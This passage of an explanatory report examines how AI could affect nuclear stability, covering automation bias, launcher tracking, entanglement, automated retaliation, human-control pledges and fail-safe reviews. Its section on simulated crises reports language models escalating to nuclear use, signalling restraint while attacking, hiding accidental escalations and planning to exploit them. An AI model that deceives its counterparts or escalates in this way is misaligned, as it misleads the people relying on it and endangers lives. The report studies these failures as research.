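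Researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

The experiment involved no AI or time pressure, and its participants were members of the public rather than officials, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to a president in a crisis. It does suggest that planning software could be dangerous even if all its figures are correct. A program asked for a full range of options will probably include some extreme ones, and these could make a limited nuclear strike more attractive. Whoever designs the list therefore has some influence over the choice. Showing options that avoid nuclear use as prominently as nuclear ones would help.

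### Who trusts the machine too much

Laboratory evidence for automation bias is older than modern AI. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for those without an aid. Students also followed some of the aid's wrong instructions even though other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted them.

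Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another researcher on military AI, tested a national security version with 9,000 adults in nine countries and published the results in 2024. Participants identified aircraft, saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be and how hard the task was. They also measured what participants knew about AI and how much they had used it.

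People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected people's choices.

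The participants were ordinary adults at a computer who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft, whereas officers train for years and answer for their mistakes. But most officers are fairly new to AI, and a short introductory course might move them from wariness into the range where overconfidence is greatest. Training would probably help more if officers worked through cases in which the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, which the Patriot crews of 2003 had not done.

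### Fear for the second strike

A nuclear state deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Most states with this ability protect some of their weapons by hiding them in submarines or moving them on trucks. Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI is making these weapons easier to find. He compares this to an insurance company's phone app, which learns a customer's driving habits well enough to detect when a teenager has taken the car. An armed force could similarly combine satellite images, hacked phones and drone video to learn a missile unit's habits.

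The World Economic Forum's *Resilience, Peace and Security* (2018) warned that a surveillance system that appeared to see everything might convince a rival that a first strike could destroy its weapons. The rival would then look for a way, however risky, to restore the balance. In a crisis, the same fear would weaken strategic stability.

Horowitz doubts that such a strike is practical. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once across a large country, pass the locations to its own missiles and hit the launchers before they moved. In the thirty minutes an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could end up anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres, though roads would narrow the search. The defender would also try to hide its launchers. Submarines are even harder to track because underwater drones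 have little room for batteries, radio waves hardly travel through seawater, and an attacker would need an enormous number of sensors even to watch the narrow passages that submarines use.

Numbers also protect a large force. If an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher, the chances multiply, as they do for independent sensors:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 10 | Chance of destroying all 100 |
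|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An attacker facing 100 launchers would need near-perfect tracking, since even one surviving missile could destroy a city. A state with only ten launchers is much more vulnerable. This calculation understates the risk in one way, because a single weakness, such as a hacked radio that every unit uses, could reveal all the launchers at once. But one trick by the defender could also save many of them.

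The attacker's real chance of success is secret, so the defender has to guess it. A government that hears its rival has made a breakthrough in AI tracking cannot tell whether that chance has risen from 50 per cent to 60 or from 95 to 99. It may disperse its launchers or loosen control over them as a precaution. AI tracking could therefore make a crisis more dangerous years before it makes a first strike possible.

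### Entanglement

Nuclear and conventional forces often share sensors, networks or bases, so an attack on one threatens the other. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "entanglement". American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear missiles and can also help defend against conventional ones. An enemy in a conventional war would have a good military reason to attack the satellites, and American leaders might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

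In a 2018 article in the journal International Security, Acton set out three ways this could lead to nuclear use. The victim may misread the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. It may believe it is about to lose the satellites and radars it needs to limit the damage of a nuclear war, and act while it still has them. Or it may fear that further attacks will leave it unable to control its nuclear forces. In the last two cases, the victim may feel pressure to escalate even if it understands that the enemy's aims are conventional.

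The war in Ukraine has partly tested whether conventional attacks on nuclear forces and their warning systems lead to nuclear escalation. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck radars in Russia's nuclear warning system. Ukrainian officials said that the radars monitored their forces, but American officials worried about Moscow's reaction. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons but had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons in either case. This is somewhat reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. It would have had more reason to expect one if American forces had carried out the same attacks.

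A joint command network could increase entanglement between conventional and nuclear command. If conventional commanders depend on AI to sort their data, the computers that run it become valuable targets, and if nuclear messages use the same links, an attack on those computers could disrupt both kinds of command. The benefit of sharing links is that messages have more routes, so a nuclear order, or an order to hold fire, is more likely to get through. Designers could keep much of that benefit by letting nuclear messages use conventional links in an emergency while ensuring that nuclear command never depends on them.

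### Why armed forces may be careful

Horowitz thinks it is often unconvincing to assume, as many warnings about AI and nuclear weapons do, that governments will behave foolishly. Armed forces want weapons that work and warning systems that don't report false attacks. Modern militaries test equipment strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has already slowed its adoption in the American military. Leaders also want to decide for themselves whether a war escalates. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use.

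Humans are also a poor standard of safety. Tired, angry or badly trained people make deadly mistakes, some of which software could prevent. The crew of the Vincennes believed an airliner was descending while their computer correctly showed it climbing.

Faster detection could give leaders more time. If a submarine's missile arrives ten minutes after launch, and officers need seven minutes to detect it, check the warning and reach the president, the president has three minutes to decide. If AI cuts the seven minutes to four, the president has six. The extra time makes war less likely if people use it to check a second sensor, but not if military planners use it to prepare a faster launch.

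Uncrewed weapons might reduce the pressure on a small nuclear power to fire first. An uncrewed submarine that could stay at sea for years would be harder to destroy than one that regularly returned to port. Nuclear powers also already plan for losing a conventional war quickly, so an AI-driven defeat would not catch them completely unprepared.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. This is persuasive about the launch decision, which governments guard most closely, but less reassuring about the systems and information that inform it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence systems may create false confidence in what leaders are told. The error about the Chinese ship began in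 these conventional systems, which nobody tested to the standards used for nuclear systems. CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

### Confidence and caution

Horowitz theorizes that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in nuclear roles that offer speed but less reliability. A government that knows its submarines will survive can wait for a human to check an alarm, while one that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first half hour may prefer a fast machine that is sometimes wrong. On this view, the United States should be cautious, and North Korea and perhaps Pakistan should find automation more tempting.

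He also expects attitudes to AI to change over time. New technologies often go through a period of hype, when people trust them too much. After disappointments or accidents, people may trust them too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. Eventually experience brings trust into line with performance. The first period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, but the second also carries risk, because officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm.

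Political systems may also matter, because autocrats often distrust their own soldiers. AI could reduce the number of people who might refuse an order or join a coup, but it would also remove people who might notice a mistake.

Horowitz admits that researchers "lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment" of how AI affects strategic stability, because its use in nuclear systems is too new. North Korea fits his theory in some respects. It has a small arsenal and good reason to fear an attack on its leaders, and in 2022 it passed a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command. But the law may describe standing orders to officers rather than software.

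The Soviet Union is harder for Horowitz's theory to explain because it had thousands of warheads, many on submarines, yet built the most famous semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation. The theory can account for this if a state can be confident in its weapons but not that anyone will be alive to order their use. But if researchers infer low confidence from a state's decision to automate its forces, the theory will always appear right. They would need separate evidence of confidence, such as internal documents or how often a state sends its submarines to sea.

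American AI that tracks missile launchers would lower Russian, Chinese or North Korean confidence in a second strike, and the theory predicts that those states would then take more risks with AI in their own warning and launch systems. The United States could therefore make their nuclear AI more dangerous even if it were careful with its own.

### Automating retaliation on purpose

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in the 1980s. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers, and special rockets would broadcast the order to missile units across the country. Perimeter did not use machine learning, and people still took part in the launch decision.

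A retaliation system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter can make a false alarm less dangerous. Leaders who are sure that their country will retaliate even if they die have less reason to launch on warning, so they can wait to see whether any warheads land. Perimeter also required signs of nuclear explosions, which sunlight reflecting off clouds could not produce. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it did little to deter American leaders, even if it could reassure Soviet ones.

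Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry about a more aggressive use of automated nuclear launch. Suppose that Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear strikes if other NATO members come to its aid. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation from NATO, so a sane leader would probably back down. Having a computer carry out the threat automatically could make it more credible, because the leader could no longer change their mind.

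Schwartz and Horowitz put this scenario to members of the British Parliament and the public. Participants found Russia's threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Few such experiments include politicians, whose answers are useful because they are closer to the people who would decide. But survey participants accept the scenario as given, whereas a real government would ask whether the automation existed and whether Russia could switch it off. Russia could hardly prove either point without revealing how the system worked, and it would have a strong incentive to bluff.

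The threat would be most convincing if nobody could cancel it, but that would also make a mistake impossible to stop. Even with a one in 1,000 chance of firing in error each year, such a system would have about a 3 per cent chance of causing an accidental nuclear attack over thirty years. A government might accept that risk for a few weeks during an invasion, when it wanted the threat to work. But during those weeks, NATO aircraft, jamming and cyber operations near the border would also be most likely to produce signals unlike any the software had processed before.

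## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Outsiders cannot observe how AI would affect a real nuclear crisis, so some researchers have studied simulated ones. They describe a crisis to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and record which action it selects.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started much of this work. In each simulation, eight copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten simulations of each combination. Every model escalated early on, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards.

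In simulations without a starting conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, which came to an average of 1.2 attacks per simulation because eight countries acted every day. GPT-4 and Claude 2 made none, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training made about 20 per simulation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from scholarly writing that covers how countries escalate more than how they de-escalate, but nobody has tested this.

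### Payne's tournament

The same model played all eight countries in those simulations. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each game, the two players led nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on those of the early Cold War.

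On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. These could differ, so a model could signal restraint while attacking. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions were ranked on a scale from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000), but the models received only descriptions of the actions, not the numbers.

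In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached rung 450, where nuclear strikes begin. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond talk of nuclear weapons.

| Model | Games in which it reached rung 450 (limited nuclear use) or higher | Rung 850 (threat to destroy cities) or higher | Rung 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) |
|---|---|---|---|
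| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

News coverage wrongly reported the 95 per cent as how often AI chose nuclear weapons. Payne counted 28 moves at rung 450 or above that were followed by another turn, so that the response could be seen. Even if both sides had also gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 moves. Some moves at that level were accidents, and others were threats, since rungs 850 and 950 are warnings rather than strikes.

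No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the game's rules partly explain it. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding therefore meant losing territory and getting nothing in return, such as a treaty or a grateful ally.

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one, and its median highest rung rose from 175 to 900. In one game, it was behind on the last turn, used a nuclear weapon because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won. This made sense within the game because the opponent had no later turn in which to retaliate, but a real government would still have to deal with the aftermath.

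With so few games, the change in win rate could be luck. If deadlines had no effect, a split this uneven in either direction would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The jump in escalation is stronger evidence of an effect, but the deadline games also had more frightening stories. In one of them, both players read that an enemy first strike was near and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in that story, the only time a model did so in the tournament. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

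### Accidents that only one side knows about

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. Whenever a model chose rung 125 or higher, where nuclear threats begin, the software could replace its choice with an action one to three rungs higher. The chance of this was 5, 10 or 15 per cent, depending on whether the model had just rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The software reported the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the final action.

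A small slip could have very different effects at different heights:

| Action chosen | One rung higher | Two rungs higher | Three rungs higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125: talk of using nuclear weapons | 175: move them forward | 250: test one as a warning | 350: threaten enemy forces |
| 350: threaten enemy forces | 450: strike a military target | 575: strike a base in the enemy's homeland | 725: several strikes |
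| 725: several strikes | 850: threaten cities | 950: final warning | 1,000: all-out nuclear war |
| 950: final warning | 1,000: all-out nuclear war | – | – |

In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then chose several strikes "strictly limited to military targets". An accident raised its choice by three rungs on the escalation ladder, to an attack on the enemy's capital and population. In the other game, it had chosen a final warning, from which any accident leads to all-out war.

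Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. If the chance of an accident is 10 per cent a turn, a side that spends ten turns at rung 125 or higher has a 65 per cent chance of at least one. The actual rate was probably higher than 10 per cent, because Payne counted 268 nuclear-level moves that were followed by another turn, and 46 accidents is close to the most one would expect from that many moves under the rules. This suggests that the models usually rated the risk of miscalculation as high and made nuclear moves anyway.

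No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the instructions suggested that they consider doing so. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. Claude wrote that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. GPT-5.2 wrote that its own accident had opened a "'madman' window", because Claude might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

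The models also mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate acts. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 described Claude as having a "consistent escalation bias". After another, Gemini described Claude as "willing to shatter international norms". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

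That may be too harsh, because the models often did escalate beyond their signals on purpose. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low rungs, but exceeded them 70 per cent of the time between rungs 200 and 500. Suppose that accidents happen on 10 per cent of turns. When a rival goes further than it signalled, the chance that this was an accident depends on how often it does so deliberately:

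| How often the rival exceeds its signals on purpose | Chance that a given excess was an accident |
|---|---|
| 5% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 60% | 16% |

A player facing a rival like Claude was usually right to be suspicious. Claude's habit of bluffing made real accidents almost impossible to recognise, and other players would have had little reason to believe it if it had admitted to one, since a player that lies about its plans may lie about this too. The same reasoning applies to governments, so a state that wants others to believe it after a malfunction needs a record of doing what it announces.

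The accident rule is artificial in other ways. Its accidents always escalate, whereas a real malfunction may also stop a weapon from firing. The rule also makes accidents more likely when a model rates the risk as high, but a worried commander would normally add checks, which should make accidents less likely.

### The same crisis in different words

A single game cannot show whether a model would make the same choice again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting each of 9,514 questions to eight models five times. The team, from the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote 151 scenarios, then changed the countries and added sentences to produce the questions. About half the scenarios were crises in which a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat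 or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. The rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Random choice would have given 40 per cent, since two of the five options were nuclear. Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats, and no model recommended an attack in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

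The answers were unstable: all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asks once would not see this variation. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and ten officers each ask the question once, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation. Running the question several times and showing the disagreement would be a simple safeguard.

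The choice of country affected the rate of nuclear options more than added pressure did. The average rate was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect real policies, because some states threaten early nuclear use and others promise never to strike first. The researchers also added a sentence warning that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. Together these increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM, but did not significantly increase it for the other five.

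Language can have a much larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board-game scenario in which only their own side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. In a version where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

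In a further test, the model's side was already winning easily. Claude launched in 40 per cent of the ordinary English runs. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, but was 37 per cent with an instruction to reason in Japanese. Claude's Japanese reasoning often raised moral concerns that the question did not mention. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the 93 per cent rate is too far above the other two to be chance. Touchent used a board game partly because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when the same decision is presented in another form.

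GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, with very different results:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Varied crises with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | 17% of games (rung 450 or higher) |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | 100% of games (rung 450 or higher) |
| Touchent | A launch wins and nobody can retaliate | 100% of answers in English |

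The units differ, since a game contains many decisions, but most of the variation comes from differences in the situations the researchers built. An estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons means little without a description of the situation.

### People in the same chair

People also escalate in wargames, so human players are a useful comparison. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts to play, in 48 teams, a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The game had no nuclear options. Halfway through, an American AI weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of experts in the same game.

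GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Among teams that had begun with de-escalation, 65 per cent of the human teams turned aggressive after the misfire, compared with 73 per cent of the GPT-4 teams and 86 per cent of the GPT-4o teams. The difference between the human and GPT-4 teams is within the margin of error.

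The simulated discussions differed from those of human experts more than the decisions did. The simulated experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. A staff that rehearsed a debate with such a model would miss the disagreement that makes a debate useful.

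The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a wargame in 2020 in which people rather than language models made the main decisions. They commanded forces with differing degrees of automation in a crisis in East Asia. Players signalled resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had, and the speed of the automated systems led to unintended escalation. One game cannot show how often this would happen, but human commanders using fast machines are closer to what armed forces are building than a contest between two language models is.

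None of these studies tested a human leader who receives a language model's advice during a crisis. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models work together, which would be more useful than another tournament between models.

### Would any government let a model decide?

The main objection to these experiments is that no state plans to let a language model decide on nuclear use. Peter W. Singer, a scholar of warfare, argues in AI Frontiers that leaders would never let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgment. He adds that armed forces want AI to find moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets chosen in advance. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

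Payne agrees that nobody proposes to give language models this decision, but replies that they increasingly help with the analysis leaders rely on. Rivera and colleagues had already warned that decisions about conflict involve so much complex information that leaders might come to rely on a model and carry out its suggestions with little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge. A model can also influence events without advising a leader, as a chatbot did in 2026 when it misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo.

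If people keep the launch decision, the all-out wars in Payne's tournament matter less than the nuclear threats in the benchmark, because a staff officer could easily copy a suggested threat into a list of options. The misread accidents also matter, because an analyst who asks a model why a rival's bombers moved might receive a fluent account of hostile intent that omits the possibility of a malfunction.

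Armed forces might also use language models to play the enemy in their own wargames. Payne recommends this kind of simulation, provided that researchers first check how well the models match human behaviour. In his tournament, opponents backed down after only 4 of the 28 moves at rung 450 or above, and no model ever made a concession. Without that check, a planner might assume that Beijing or Moscow would behave the same way and wrongly conclude that offering a compromise was pointless.

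The tested models are also ageing. Developers have replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which Rivera and colleagues used. The companies behind the models in Payne's tournament now offer GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. But older models can stay in use after newer ones appear. GPT-5.2 was still available in October 2026, when Jensen and colleagues finished collecting answers. The new models may behave differently from the old ones and are not necessarily safer. An armed force would have to test the exact version it uses, with its own instructions and data.

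The largest gap between these simulations and a real government would remain even with newer models. A simulated leader decides in one step from a fixed description, and the benchmark gave it no option to ask for more information. In the real false alarms and war scares, people often stopped an error by seeking more information before acting. NORAD's officers telephoned other command posts and compared their screens, and Perroots advised his commander to wait. Real institutions also add dangers that the simulations leave out, such as tired crews, rival agencies and officers who hide mistakes to protect their careers. The experiments therefore cannot show whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely, but they give armed forces an inexpensive way to find bad AI advice before a crisis.

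## Human control rules and safety reviews

Tests can reveal that an AI model gives dangerous advice, but armed forces also need rules and equipment that stop bad advice when the tests miss it. On nuclear weapons, governments have mostly offered promises that people will decide. Some cover only the final decision, while others also cover the warnings and analysis behind it.

### What the pledges cover

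In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement ahead of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to what leaders learn before they decide, but "critical" weakens it. For example, a program that sorts satellite images for hundreds of analysts may not seem critical until one of its errors reaches a president.

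Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower principle in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under this wording, software could still detect an attack, judge it genuine, recommend a response and transmit the order, as long as a person approved the response before the order went out. The agreement was still progress, because an American official had publicly asked China and Russia for such a promise six months earlier. Russia joined neither the 2022 statement nor the 2024 understanding.

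In December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence law that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The provision covers how the president's orders reach the weapons, but leaves out the sensor information that reaches the president. The 2022 US nuclear policy review covered both, but a new administration can replace it without asking Congress.

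*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution proposed by Mexico, has the broadest wording. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of whole nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

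| Pledge | What people must control | Warning and advice covered? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision | Yes, if "critical" | Political promise |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political promise |
| American defence law, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | Hardly | Statement of policy |
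| UN General Assembly, 2025 | The whole command system | Yes | Not binding |

### Why the nuclear powers did not support the UN resolution

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina and Burundi, which have no nuclear weapons, had also opposed it in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

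Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise governments' objections to the resolution. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow, because AI creates nuclear risks outside command systems too. It also complained that the text overlooked differences in how states run these systems and how much they disclose about them.

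The Western objection has some basis. The resolution mentions AI's opportunities only in connection with disarmament and reducing nuclear risk, although AI might also help officers spot a faulty sensor. But the objection is about balance, and France and Britain had already promised human control in fairly similar words. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid even non-binding expectations about their forces. They also had reason for caution because the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight". A strict reading might require a person to supervise every step in filtering satellite data and routing messages, which computers have done for decades.

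Russia's argument would be more convincing if the nuclear powers were holding the talks it wanted. Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that they had not held sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. The United States has also hardened its position. Klare reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) that it voted against a companion resolution on military AI in general after supporting a similar one in 2024. American diplomats said the new text risked leading to a "global governance regime" for the technology.

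The Assembly added the use of AI in nuclear command to the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. Two months earlier, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts had appealed from Rome for governments to act. Meanwhile, armed forces are already using AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission. He mentioned analysing "vast data streams", work that the US–China understanding does not cover.

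### A few minutes to agree with the machine

Suppose satellite data indicate that missiles will reach Washington in under thirty minutes. An AI model combines the data, rates an attack as 97 per cent likely and ranks three responses. The president has six minutes and consults five advisers, who have read only the model's assessment. All five recommend the first response, and the president orders it. A person made the decision, but the five advisers in effect gave him one opinion, because an error in the assessment could have misled them all.

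The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, doubts that human control means much in such a case. In its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that AI may shorten the time for decisions so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. Kimball adds that the speed may also weaken human oversight of plans prepared long before a crisis. A president who chooses freely from a list of options has little control if nobody carefully examined how they got on it.

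Armed forces could measure human control by how often officers reject an AI system's assessment when it is wrong. They could mix false alarms and simulated attacks in drills and record what the crews do. If crews rejected all 29 false alarms in a test, this would show with 95 per cent confidence that they reject at least 90 per cent of such alarms. The simulated attacks are necessary because a crew that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The results would probably overstate how well crews would perform in a real crisis, because crews in a drill know that no city is about to be destroyed.

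### The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Nuclear pledges also leave out conventional weapons, even though they can hit nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. It cites India's 2025 strikes on Pakistan as an attack of this kind. India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

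Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention takes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block one. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons and their use, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). An earlier draft, quoted by ThePrint, called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which leaves a lot of room for argument about what suits each context.

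Members then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty text in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador suggested 15 days each in 2027 and 2028, with a draft by the end. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

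The Geneva conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that members told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 but put off deciding whether it would be binding. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and its foreign ministry called new restrictions "premature", according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

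The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. The pessimistic view seems more accurate, because the countries that prevented a treaty mandate in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines, but it would not bind the great powers that stayed out.

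Even a strong treaty might do little to prevent a flash war. The talks mostly concern whether a weapon can comply with the laws of war, for example by sparing civilians. Two drone forces could attack only lawful military targets and still escalate against each other within seconds. Requiring a person to approve each attack would slow them down, but letting a person approve a whole mission in advance would not. To reduce the risk of escalation, negotiators would have to address how fast weapons may respond to one another and how close to a rival's forces they may operate on their own.

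### How a fail-safe review works

A government can also look for dangers in its own nuclear forces without anyone else's agreement. One way is a fail-safe review, a broad, independent and periodic study of how to protect nuclear systems against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The American government held one from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. It helped lead to new locks on submarine missiles, which crews had until then been physically able to launch without an outside code. Congress ordered another review in the defence law for 2022.

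Reviewers need security clearances, but they should not work for the commands they examine. They can trace a warning from the sensor to the president and an order from the president to the weapon, asking at each step what a broken part, a false message or a disloyal insider could do. They also need to look for any single event that would defeat several safeguards at once, as a bomber crash could have done at Thule.

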